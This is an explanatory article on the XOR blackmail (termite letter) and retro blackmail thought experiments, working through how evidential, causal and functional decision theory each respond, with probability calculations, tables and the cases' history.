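# XOR blackmail and retro blackmail: cases that test evidential, causal and functional decision theory

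## What happens in these cases, and which theories do they test?

XOR blackmail is a thought experiment in decision theory, the branch of philosophy that asks how an agent should choose given her beliefs and desires. "XOR" stands for "exclusive or", which holds when exactly one of two statements is true. An honest and very accurate predictor sends a homeowner a letter asking for money, on terms that make its arrival evidence about whether her house has termites. Philosophers use the case to compare evidential decision theory (EDT), causal decision theory (CDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). An agent who follows EDT pays, although paying doesn't affect the house. Agents who follow CDT or FDT refuse. The two people who devised the original version of XOR blackmail also devised retro blackmail, a separate case in which an agent who follows CDT pays.

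### The termite letter

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, begin with a rumor. An agent has heard that termites have overrun her house. If the rumor is true, the damage will come to $1,000,000, but she does not know whether to believe it. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out the truth and drafts a letter to her. In it the predictor claims to know whether she has termites, and to have sent the letter if and only if exactly one of these conditions holds:

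- (i) the rumor is false, and she is going to pay the predictor $1,000 upon receiving the letter;
- (ii) the rumor is true, and she will not pay upon receiving the letter.

The predictor then forecasts what she would do if she received the letter, checks the forecast against the state of the house, and sends the letter only if (i) or (ii) holds. So whenever the letter arrives, its contents are true. She receives the letter and must decide whether to pay.

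Conditions (i) and (ii) cannot both hold, since one requires a sound house and the other an infested one. There are four combinations to consider, since the house may be sound or infested and the recipient may pay or refuse.

| State of the house | What she would do on receiving the letter | Condition that holds | Does the predictor send it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termites | Pay | Neither | No |
| Termites | Refuse | (ii) | Yes |
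| No termites | Pay | (i) | Yes |
| No termites | Refuse | Neither | No |

The second column describes a disposition, which the agent has whether or not a letter comes. A homeowner with termites who would pay never gets the chance to, because the predictor foresees this and sends no letter.

In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers developed FDT, Nate Soares further sorts the four combinations by how the agent would respond to the letter. If she would refuse, the only possible histories are termites with a letter and a sound house without one. If she would pay, they are a sound house with a letter and termites without one. Her response determines which pair is possible, but it doesn't affect whether the house has termites, because that was settled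 before the predictor wrote anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the story in almost the same words. They assume an infallible predictor only to keep the reasoning short, and they call substituting a fallible one a trivial exercise. Soares tells the correspondent that the problem works equally well with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and probably works even at 51% accuracy if termites cost enough more than the payment.

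### Why the name is in dispute

The predictor in the termite case controls only whether a letter goes out. It did not bring the termites, does not offer to remove them, and will do nothing to the house or its owner if she keeps her money. The letter contains no threat, unlike ordinary blackmail, in which the blackmailer threatens to do something harmful unless the victim pays.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing as EY in the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, objects to the name because the case is not what people normally understand by blackmail. Yudkowsky's entry suggests "termite dilemma" instead and shortens the letter. In this version, the recipient owns an apartment complex, and the predictor writes that exactly one of two things is true: the owner will pay $1,000, or the building already has a terrible infestation. The predictor adds in parentheses, "I didn't put it there". The condition is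 logically the same as before, but the predictor behaves slightly differently. The predictor in Soares and Levinstein's story sends the letter whenever the condition holds, while Yudkowsky's predictor only has to avoid lying and can choose which true letters to send. Such a predictor earns nothing by writing to people who will refuse, though a few letters to owners who do have termites might help build credibility.

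Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a case of blackmail proper, the mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Refusing after the program has started causes the harm, whereas in the termite case refusing is only correlated with it. The disputes about the termite case depend on whether that correlation should count as a reason to pay. Despite this difference, the older name remains in use, including in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024).

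### The three theories

Under EDT, CDT and FDT, an agent evaluates an act by multiplying the value of its outcome in each possible state of the world by a probability, then adding up the products. She chooses the act with the highest total. The theories differ in which probability she uses. The formulas below follow Soares and Levinstein, with simpler notation: *a* is an act, *s* is a state of the world, *u(a, s)* is the value of the outcome they produce, and *P* is the agent's degrees of belief.

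Evidential decision theory is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on your performing it:

EDT: V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

P(s | a) is the probability of state s given that she performs act a. An act scores high when learning that she had performed it would be good news.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the sum with a student who puts her chance of passing an exam at 90% if she studies and 20% if she does not. She doesn't enjoy studying, so if she studies, she values a pass at 1 and a failure at −8. If she enjoys herself instead, she values a pass at 5 and a failure at −2. Studying scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

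Causal decision theory is the rule to choose the act that would cause the best expected outcome, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence:

CDT: V(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(act = a)) × u(a, s)

The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To apply it, the agent sets her act to *a* in her model of the world, recalculates everything causally downstream of the act, and leaves the rest as it was. The two formulas agree in the student's case, because studying raises her chance of passing by causing her to know more. They differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Anyone who learned that she took the $1 would guess that she had a reason, perhaps a strange man nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000, and EDT uses this guess. CDT uses the counterfactual in which she takes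 the $1 instead of the $100 and nothing else about the world is different, which leaves her poorer.

Functional decision theory is the rule to choose the output of your decision procedure that gives the best expected outcome, counting its effect on accurate predictions of that procedure:

FDT: V(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) × u(a, s)

Here FDT(P, G) stands for the output of the agent's decision procedure, which she treats as a mathematical function. Its inputs are her beliefs *P* and a map *G* of what depends on what. Suppose two working pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048 and display 7336. Neither causes the other's display, yet it would be odd to imagine one giving a different answer while the other stayed the same. Yudkowsky and Soares use the term subjunctive dependence for this relation, in which two systems' outputs vary together because they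 compute the same function. On this view, an accurate predictor has something like a working copy of the agent's decision procedure, so when the agent imagines deciding differently, she should imagine the prediction changing too.

According to Isaacs and Levinstein, CDT and FDT use the same equation but differ in what they hold fixed. A causal agent holds a past prediction fixed because the physical act cannot affect it, while a functional agent lets it vary because it depends on the decision procedure.

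FDT is incomplete, as its proponents acknowledge. It requires an agent to consider what would happen if a function gave a different output for the same input. A different output is logically impossible, and nobody has a general theory of how to reason about logical impossibilities. Yudkowsky and Soares also do not know how an agent could work out the map *G* from observation. In simple cases, they rely on it being clear what depends on the procedure and what does not.

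The theories also handle observations, such as the arrival of a letter, differently. Agents who follow EDT or CDT first update their beliefs on what they have seen, then compare their options. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formulation of FDT, the agent instead asks what her procedure should output when its input is "the letter has come", and she allows that the letter might not have come if the output were different.

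### Newcomb's problem

The standard test of these theories is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

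Under EDT she should take one box. Given that she one-boxes, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, it is 1% likely to be full, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

A causal agent reasons that the opaque box is already either full or empty and that her choice cannot change this. Let *p* be her probability that it is full. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any *p*. She therefore takes both boxes, and she usually finds the opaque one empty because the predictor can follow the same reasoning.

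FDT gives the same answer as EDT, and even the same expected payoffs ($990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing), but its reasoning looks more like CDT's. An agent following FDT asks what would happen if her decision procedure output "one box". She would take one box, and the predictor, who had worked out what that procedure would do, would probably have filled it.

Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years without agreeing on the right answer. Schwarz sets out the main considerations for each side. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, while most of those who took two left with a thousand. Two-boxers ask the agent to imagine a friend who can see inside the opaque box and would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw there.

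EDT and FDT both recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which limits the problem's use against EDT. In 1981 David Lewis accused evidentialists of following "an irrational policy of managing the news", in which they choose an act because it is evidence of a good outcome, though it does nothing to cause that outcome. One-boxing by itself is poor evidence of such a policy because, as Isaacs and Levinstein observe, functional agents also take one box, and they do so because of what they think depends on their decision procedure, regardless of whether the act is good news. Isaacs and Levinstein argue that Lewis's charge would be stronger with a case in which EDT had a more plainly unreasonable implication that other standard theories did not share.

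Philosophers already had a candidate in the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A simple evidential agent gives up smoking to avoid bad news about the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the example. It works only if the agent is unsure of her own desires. Also, nobody in a population of evidential agents would smoke, so the correlation that worries them would not exist. Soares and Levinstein used the termite letter instead, partly because the agent in that case can know what she wants.

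### From a stock-market scandal to termites

The first version of the puzzle had no termites. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called it Evidential Blackmail in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a technical report that MIRI announced on December 16, 2014 (*New report*, 2014). Later authors cite the extended 2015 version for the case. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to define exactly what makes a decision the best one available, as groundwork for AI systems whose choices people could trust, so the agent in their story is a machine.

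This machine has grown rich trading on the stock market. There are rumors about the chief executive of a company it has invested in. The machine assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would force the executive to resign, in which case it expects to lose $150 million. An AI researcher known for honesty has the machine's source code and can predict its reactions perfectly. The researcher finds out whether there will be a scandal, then predicts whether the machine would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. The researcher sends the message if there will be no scandal and the machine would pay, or if there will be a scandal and the machine would not pay. In the message, the researcher explains the whole procedure without saying which of the two situations is the actual one, and asks for the $100 million.

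This case has the same logic as the termite letter, with a scandal in place of the infestation, but the researcher demands two-thirds of the possible loss, while the termite predictor asks for a thousandth. The stock-market story also specifies the probability of the bad event before any message comes, which the termite story doesn't, so a reader can calculate how often an agent of a given type will hear from the researcher. The source code helps explain why the researcher's prediction is accurate, whereas the termite story doesn't explain how its predictor can predict the homeowner.

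The termites and the name "XOR Blackmail" appear in the paper that Soares and Levinstein presented at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle in May 2017, which credits the case to Soares and Fallenstein in a footnote. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement from that March, calls it a "new decision problem", though the story was newer than the underlying structure. Yudkowsky and Soares used the termite version again in October 2017 as one of their main examples against EDT. A revised version of the workshop paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* with the order of the authors reversed. It presents FDT to a general philosophical readership as a rival to both EDT and CDT.

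### How retro blackmail differs

Retro blackmail, also from Soares and Fallenstein, involves a real threat, unlike XOR blackmail, in which the letter is about a fact that is already fixed. The blackmailer bases the threat on the agent's original source code, which the blackmailer obtained before the agent had a chance to change itself.

The case also divides the theories differently. The causal agent, who keeps her money in the termite case, pays here. Soares and Fallenstein say only that EDT suffers from a "similar instability" and don't work through the story for an evidential agent. They argue that refusing requires an agent to treat her choice as the output of an algorithm that the blackmailer can also examine, an idea they take from Wei Dai's 2009 updateless decision theory. FDT, which did not yet have that name when they wrote, generalizes Dai's theory, and the FDT entry in the last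 row below is based on this connection.

| Case | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Takes one box | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
| XOR blackmail (the termite letter) | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Retro blackmail | Not worked out by Soares and Fallenstein | Pays | Refuses |

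## Why does an evidential agent pay?

Once the homeowner has the letter, paying is evidence that her house has no termites, and refusing is evidence that it does. If she follows EDT, she pays for that reason, even if she knows that the money won't affect the house.

### The calculation with an infallible predictor

An evidential agent updates on the letter before she compares her options, so each probability she uses is conditional on both the letter and an act. Only two of the four combinations of house and response are compatible with the letter. She reasons as follows:

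1. Suppose I have the letter and I pay. Then condition (i) holds and the house is sound. I lose $1,000.
2. Suppose I have the letter and I refuse. Then condition (ii) holds and the house has termites. I lose $1,000,000.
3. The first loss is much smaller, so I should pay.

In the notation of the EDT formula, with the infested house first in each sum:

V(pay) = 0 × (−$1,001,000) + 1 × (−$1,000) = −$1,000

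V(refuse) = 1 × (−$1,000,000) + 0 × $0 = −$1,000,000

The figure of −$1,001,000, the value of paying and having termites anyway, has no weight.

Neither sum depends on how likely the agent originally thought the rumor was, so she will pay even if she thought termites very unlikely. *Exploiting EDT* (Fallenstein 2014), a forum post that set out the stock-market version a month before the technical report, gives an example. Before the researcher's message arrives, the trading machine has a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million, which is an expected loss of $600,000. Once the message arrives, the machine pays $100 million to avoid what had been a remote risk. By the same reasoning, the homeowner would pay any sum below $1,000,000.

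The calculation works only if the agent gives each act a nonzero probability. If she is certain that she will refuse, the probability of termites given that she pays is undefined, and some defenses of EDT start from what an agent knows about her own choice.

### Where the correlation comes from

Before the letter comes, the agent's willingness to pay is no evidence about whether her house has termites. Termites infest houses regardless of how the owners would respond to such a letter. If 10% of the houses in a town have termites, then so do about 10% of the houses whose owners would pay and about 10% of those whose owners would refuse.

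The lecture notes *XOR Blackmail* (Melas Kyriazi, 2023) represent the case as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which. Arrows run to the letter from both termites and the agent's policy, but no arrow connects termites and policy. The notes assume a 10% chance of termites and an agent who settles her policy by tossing a fair coin, which gives the following probabilities before the predictor acts.

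| State of the house | Policy | Probability before the letter | Does the letter come? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termites | Pay | 5% | No |
| Termites | Refuse | 5% | Yes |
| No termites | Pay | 45% | Yes |
| No termites | Refuse | 45% | No |

The letter rules out the first and last rows. The two remaining rows have probabilities in the ratio 5 to 45, so an agent who has the letter but hasn't looked at the coin still gives termites a 10% chance. With a fair coin, the letter alone is no evidence about termites, but it links termites to the agent's policy. If she sees that the coin has told her to pay, the chance of termites falls to zero, and if it has told her to refuse, the chance rises to 100%.

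The letter is a common effect of the termites and the policy, since both help determine whether it comes. Conditioning on a common effect can make independent causes correlated, as when people see only the cases that have passed some filter. Suppose 100 restaurants open in a town. Half cook well, half are on the main street, and cooking has nothing to do with location, so there are 25 restaurants in each of the four combinations. The 25 that cook badly on back streets soon close. Among the remaining 75, every back-street restaurant is good, while only half of those on the main street are. A visitor therefore has good reason to look for dinner on a back street, but moving a bad restaurant there from the main street would not improve its cooking.

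On this comparison, the evidential homeowner looks like the restaurant owner who moves to a back street, but the comparison is unfair to her in one respect. Moving a bad restaurant to a back street breaks the pattern the owner relied on, while the homeowner's decision always fits the pattern because the predictor has forecast it, however she reaches it. Ordinary selection effects usually stop being a guide once people act on them, so it is easy to explain why nobody should rely on them in choosing. That explanation doesn't work here, because if the predictor is infallible, nobody who pays on receiving the letter ever has termites, even if they pay because of the correlation.

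Fallenstein writes that the case works by the same mechanism that makes evidential agents take one box in Newcomb's problem. The calculations are alike, since in both an act changes the probability of something already settled, but the correlations arise differently. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's way of deciding influences the forecast, and the forecast determines whether there is money in the box. Someone disposed to take one box can therefore expect a full one before she has observed anything. In the termite case, the forecast influences only the letter, so an owner who resolves in advance to pay has no reason to think termites are less likely until the letter arrives.

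An evidential agent who knew of the scheme in advance might therefore try to avoid the letter. In a comment on Fallenstein's post, the user abramdemski points out that if the machine knew of the researcher's plans ahead of time, it would send the researcher's emails straight to its spam folder.

### When the predictor makes mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares leave their readers the exercise of replacing the infallible predictor with a fallible one. This requires only Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let *p* be the agent's probability of termites before she gets the letter, and let *q* be the predictor's accuracy, the chance that its forecast matches what she would do. Assume that *q* is the same for people who would pay and people who would refuse, and that it doesn't depend on whether the house has termites. The predictor is still honest,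 but its letter can now be false because its forecast can be wrong.

Take an owner who would pay. If she has termites, the letter comes only when the predictor wrongly expects her to refuse, which has probability 1 − q. If her house is sound, the letter comes when the predictor gets her right, which has probability q. So:

P(termites | letter, pay) = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

For an owner who would refuse, the two chances change places. With termites she gets the letter when the forecast is right, and without them she gets it when the forecast is wrong:

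P(termites | letter, refuse) = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

The agent's estimate of how likely she was to pay cancels out of both formulas, because each takes one response as given. Melas Kyriazi's fair coin could therefore be heavily biased without changing the result, as long as it could still land either way.

Now let *p* be 0.1 and *q* be 0.9, and suppose there are 1,000 owners who would pay. The predictor misjudges 10 of the 100 with termites and sends them letters. It correctly judges 810 of the 900 without termites and sends them letters too. Of the 820 owners with letters, 10 have termites, or about 1.2%. Among 1,000 owners who would refuse, the predictor sends letters to 90 of the 100 with termites, and to 90 of the 900 without because it misjudges them. Half of these 180 letters go to owners with termites.

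An owner who pays therefore expects to lose the $1,000 plus about 1.2% of $1,000,000, or about $13,200 in total. An owner who refuses expects to lose 50% of $1,000,000, or $500,000. EDT still recommends paying, and would do so for any demand up to about $487,800.

A predictor who is right 90% of the time leaves the refuser with only an even chance of termites, because sound houses are nine times as common as infested ones to begin with. Refusing multiplies the odds of termites by q / (1 − q), where q is the predictor's accuracy. At 90% accuracy this factor is 9, so odds of 1 to 9 become even. Paying divides the odds by the same factor, which makes them 1 to 81.

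### How accurate does the predictor have to be?

The next table keeps the 10% prior and varies the accuracy. The losses are rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Accuracy | Chance of termites if she pays | Chance of termites if she refuses | Expected loss if she pays | Expected loss if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 91.7% | $2,100 | $916,700 |
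| 90% | 1.2% | 50% | $13,200 | $500,000 |
| 60% | 6.9% | 14.3% | $70,000 | $142,900 |
| 51% | 9.6% | 10.4% | $97,500 | $103,700 |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | $101,000 | $100,000 |

If the forecast is 50% accurate, it is no better than a coin toss, and the letter is useless as evidence. The agent then refuses to pay, because paying would only cost her $1,000, but at 51% accuracy she pays.

To find where she switches, compare what paying costs with what it is worth as evidence. Paying costs $1,000, which is a thousandth of the damage. EDT therefore recommends it whenever the chance of termites is more than 0.1 percentage points lower given that she pays than given that she refuses. Subtracting one formula from the other gives the exact difference:

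p(1 − p)(2q − 1) / {[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] × [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]}

When *q* is close to one half, each square bracket is also close to one half, and the difference is approximately 4p(1 − p)(2q − 1). If *c* is the demand and *D* is the damage, she pays when the accuracy is above roughly

q = 1/2 + c / [8p(1 − p)D]

For a prior of 10%, this comes to 0.5014, so a predictor who is right only about 14 times in 10,000 more often than a coin flip can get $1,000 out of an evidential agent.

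The threshold depends on the prior as well as on the stakes. It is lowest, at 50.05%, when the agent's prior for termites is 50%. With a prior of 1% it rises to about 51.3%, because weak evidence rarely shifts a small probability by even a tenth of a percentage point. With the usual sums of money, the 51% accuracy that Soares mentions in the exchange MIRI published is enough for any prior between about 1.3% and 98.7%.

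Newcomb's problem has a similar threshold. An evidential agent takes one box whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) makes the general point that a predictor can be only slightly better than random and still create a problem like Newcomb's if the stakes are high enough.

The result is much less robust in Soares and Fallenstein's original stock-market story, because the researcher demands two-thirds of the possible loss and the prior probability of a scandal is only 0.4%. If the researcher were right 99% of the time, a refusal would raise the probability of a scandal to about 28%. The machine would then expect to lose about $43 million by refusing and slightly more than $100 million by paying, so it would refuse. It pays only if the researcher's accuracy is at least about 99.8%. The termite version better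 shows that the problem for EDT doesn't require an impossibly accurate predictor, because the demand is small.

### The case for paying

A defender of EDT can point out that, if the predictor is infallible, everyone who receives the letter and pays loses $1,000 but has no termites, while everyone who receives it and refuses has termites. The homeowner has received the letter, so she will join one of these groups, and she knows that the payers are better off. After paying, she would be right to believe that her house has no termites and to cancel the exterminator.

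Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT but describe its reasoning fairly. On this reasoning, an agent who wants to know how well she would do by performing an act should consider only the possible worlds in which she performs it. The probability of termites in those worlds is their probability conditional on the act. From this point of view, it would be strange to give any weight to a world in which she has the letter, pays, and has termites, because she knows that an infallible predictor has made that combination impossible.

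The obvious objection is that paying leaves her $1,000 poorer whether or not the house has termites. Philosophers call this a dominance argument, because one option, here refusing to pay, does better in every state.

An evidentialist can answer that dominance arguments are not always reliable. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Whether she is going to pass or fail, she would rather do so without the work, so she concludes that not studying is the dominant option. Her argument is bad because her chance of passing depends on whether she studies. Dominance reasoning is safe only when the states are independent of the acts, and once the letter has arrived, the probability of termites is not independent of whether the homeowner pays.

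The reply to this is that "independent" can mean causally independent or statistically independent. Studying makes the student more likely to pass, so she would reduce her chance by not studying. Paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. The termites and the owner's way of deciding both helped to produce the letter, and her way of deciding also produces the payment. Her payment and the state of the house are correlated only because the predictor compared the house with its prediction of her payment and wrote to her when the two met its condition.

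In Yudkowsky's entry *termite dilemma*, the predictor writes to an evidential owner whose building is sound, and she makes the letter true by paying. If she had kept her money, the building would still have been sound and the letter would have been false. An infallible predictor never sends a false letter, so an evidential agent gives this possibility no weight. Her critics think she should consider it, because it shows what she would gain by refusing.

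How owners would reply also affects which of them receive the letter. Suppose that 10% of houses have termites and that an infallible predictor deals with 1,000 owners who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse, with 100 infested houses in each group. The predictor writes to the 900 payers with sound houses and to the 100 refusers with infested ones. Payers who get letters have better houses than refusers who get letters, but only because of how the predictor selects recipients. The comparison leaves out the 100 payers with termites, who get no letter. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers do better than two-boxers even when everybody is counted. The evidentialist's appeal to results is therefore weaker in the termite case, where it works only among people who have already received the letter. A further objection is the cost of a disposition to pay across all these owners.

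None of this shows that the evidential agent is mistaken about probability. She can accept that the termites came first, that the predictor selected her, and that her money will have no effect on the house, and still point out that, given everything she knows, including the letter, termites are less likely if she pays. Her critics agree, but they deny that she should use the probability of termites given that she pays to decide whether to pay.

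## How do causal and functional decision theory each arrive at refusing?

CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay in the termite case, because neither thinks paying would change the state of the house. But a CDT agent considers what would happen if her act were different, while an FDT agent considers what would happen if her decision procedure had a different output. As a result, they give incompatible descriptions of the scenario in which they pay.

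### Changing the act

A causal agent needs a graph of what causes what. In the journal version of their paper, Soares and Levinstein give her one with five nodes: the infestation, her predisposition, whether the predictor sends the letter, her act, and her payoff. The infestation and her predisposition influence whether the letter comes. The letter influences her act, and her act and the infestation together determine her payoff. No arrow leads from her act to the infestation.

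To evaluate paying, she deletes every arrow that runs into the act, sets the act to "pay", and recalculates whatever lies downstream. Only the payoff does. The infestation is upstream, so its probability stays the same whichever act she imagines:

P(termites | do(pay)) = P(termites | do(refuse)) = P(termites)

Deleting the arrows into the act removes the correlation that leads an evidential agent to pay. The letter links termites to the agent's predisposition, which influences her act. With the act cut off from the predisposition, a hypothetical act is no evidence about termites. The graph in Soares and Levinstein's earlier workshop version had no node for the predisposition. CDT recommends refusing on either graph, but on the simpler one the act is no further evidence about termites once the agent has the letter, so that graph can't represent the mistake they attribute to EDT.

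Let *r* be her probability of termites once she has read the letter. Then:

V(pay) = r × (−$1,001,000) + (1 − r) × (−$1,000) = −$1,000,000r − $1,000

V(refuse) = r × (−$1,000,000) + (1 − r) × $0 = −$1,000,000r

Paying is worse by exactly $1,000, whatever *r* is. If she had a 10% prior for termites and was as likely to pay as to refuse, *r* is still 10%, and she compares a loss of $101,000 from paying with a loss of $100,000 from refusing. If she already knows that she refuses such demands and that the predictor is infallible, she can infer from the letter that she has termites, so she compares a loss of $1,001,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and still refuses.

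Her decision is also stable. As she becomes more confident that she will refuse, she becomes more confident that she has termites, but this lowers the value of both options equally. In some other problems with predictors, however, a causal agent has trouble settling on either option, because leaning towards one makes the other look better.

### Changing the output of the procedure

A functional agent also uses a graph, but hers shows subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case of it. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, what she writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if it had displayed something else. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence, their colors are not subjunctively dependent, because buying a green one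 for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

This relation can hold even if the predictor doesn't run a copy of the agent. Soares and Levinstein allow a predictor who looks up the agent's behavior in a reliable appointment book, since the entries would have been different if her procedure had a different output. They contrast this with a predictor in Newcomb's problem who forecasts from eye color alone, after noticing that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. That forecast may be accurate, but it doesn't depend on how the agent decides, so a functional agent who knew the method would take both boxes.

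In the termite case, the letter depends on the forecast, and the forecast depends on what the agent's procedure outputs when its input is "the letter has come". A causal agent intervenes on her act, but a functional agent intervenes one step earlier, on the output, and works out how everything that depends on it would change. Setting the output to "pay" changes what she would do with a letter and the conditions under which one arrives, but it doesn't change the probability of termites, because the termites don't depend on the output.

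Let *p* be her probability of termites before any letter comes, and let the predictor be infallible. If her procedure outputs "pay", then with probability *p* she has termites, gets no letter and loses $1,000,000. With probability 1 − p her house is sound, and she gets the letter and loses $1,000. If her procedure outputs "refuse", she loses $1,000,000 when she has termites and nothing when she doesn't:

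V(pay) = −$1,000,000p − $1,000(1 − p)

V(refuse) = −$1,000,000p

For the functional agent, refusing is better than paying by an expected $1,000(1 − p), where p is the prior probability of termites. With a 10% prior, her expected loss is $100,900 if her policy is to pay and $100,000 if it is to refuse. This $900 advantage is smaller than the causal agent's $1,000 because someone who would pay receives no letter if she has termites, and so doesn't pay in that case.

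These are the values Soares uses in the exchange that MIRI published. The journal version gives −$1,001,000p − $1,000(1 − p) for paying, which charges the agent $1,000 even when no letter comes. This makes paying look a little worse than it is, but it doesn't change which option has the higher value.

A functional agent refuses however accurate the predictor is, while EDT's advice depends on the accuracy. With a 10% prior probability of termites and a predictor who is right 90% of the time, an agent who would pay gets the letter 82% of the time. Her policy therefore costs her $820 on average and doesn't make termites any less likely.

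### "What if you had paid?"

Yudkowsky and Soares call their causal agent Carl and their functional agent Fiona. Suppose each has termites in the house, received the letter and refused to pay. Someone then asks each what would have happened if they had paid.

Carl answers that if he had paid, he would still have received the letter, the house would still have had termites, and he would have been $1,000 poorer. Fiona answers that if she had paid, the predictor would have foreseen it and sent no letter, but she would still have had termites.

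Carl's and Fiona's answers differ because each drops a different fact when imagining that the homeowner pays. In the actual case, the house is infested, the letter came, and the predictor was right. These facts can't all hold if the homeowner pays, because an accurate predictor doesn't send the letter to someone who has termites and would pay. Carl keeps the termites and the letter, so he has to imagine that the predictor was wrong. Fiona keeps the termites and the predictor's accuracy, so she imagines that no letter came. An evidential agent, who uses conditional probabilities instead of counterfactuals, keeps the letter and the predictor's accuracy. She pays because, given those two facts, paying implies that the house has no termites.

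Yudkowsky and Soares find Carl's answer odd because he knows that the predictor is infallible, and they regard it as a sign of a general fault in CDT. When a causal agent imagines acting differently, she treats her act as unconnected with any prediction of it, as though a perfect predictor could foresee all of her behavior except the decision she is making now. This doesn't harm Carl in the termite case, where all that matters is whether paying gets rid of termites, and he is right that it doesn't. The same reasoning does harm causal agents in other cases.

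Soares and Levinstein borrow an example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted whether she will be in Damascus or Aleppo and has chosen his city to match. She dies if they are in the same city. She values her life at $1,000 and can travel for free. She can also pay $1 for a truly random coin, which even Death can't predict, and let it decide where she goes.

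Let *d* be her probability that Death will be in Damascus. By CDT's calculation, fleeing is worth $1,000d and staying is worth $1,000(1 − d). At least one of these is $500 or more, while the coin is worth $500 − $1 = $499. So she doesn't buy it and is certain to die, though the coin would have given her an even chance of living. She went wrong by holding Death's location fixed while she varied her own, just as Carl held the letter fixed while he varied his payment. In a footnote to the workshop version, Soares and Levinstein leave open that another version of CDT might recommend buying the coin.

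A causalist can reply that Carl is certain the predictor has correctly forecast what he will do, so he isn't predicting an error. His answer concerns an act he doesn't perform, and he holds the past fixed because his act couldn't have changed it. People often reason this way. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, describes two people on top of a tall building with no net below. One says that the other would die if she jumped. The other replies that she has no death wish, so there would be a net if she jumped. Neither seems to have said anything false, because the first holds fixed the lack of a net and the second holds fixed her wish to live. Carl's answer is like the first remark, and Fiona's is like the second. A causalist thinks that only the first kind is useful for deciding whether to jump.

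A hypothetical in which an infallible predictor is wrong is still awkward. Gallow discusses a similar problem about the laws of nature. If the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together settle what everyone does. It seems true that if you had chosen differently, the distant past would have been the same. It also seems true that no law would have been broken. Together, these two claims imply that you would have chosen exactly as you did. David Lewis therefore accepted that a law would have been broken, and Cian Dorr that the past would have been different all the way back. Gallow keeps both claims and rejects the principle that lets us combine them. On this view, two claims about what would have happened can each be true even if something they jointly imply is not.

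Gallow wants CDT to avoid bad bets. Suppose you are certain what the initial conditions of the universe were. One bet pays $10 if you are right about them and nothing if you are wrong, and another pays $1 if you are right and $11 if you are wrong. You should obviously take the first. But if you think the initial conditions would have been different had you chosen differently, CDT recommends the second, which you are certain will pay only $1. This is because if you take the first bet, you will think the second would have paid $11, and if you take the second, you will think the first would have paid nothing.

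Gallow doesn't discuss predictors, but Carl could argue in a similar way. He could say that if he had paid, the letter would still have come to an infested house, and also that if he had paid, the predictor would not have erred, while refusing to combine the two claims. The analogy is imperfect, because Gallow holds the laws fixed on the grounds that our choices don't influence whether a law is broken. Whether an existing forecast is correct does seem to depend on what the agent then does, just as a horse's performance today settles whether yesterday's tip was good. Carl is probably better off with the simpler reply that the forecast would have been wrong if he had paid, but he isn't going to pay, so it isn't wrong.

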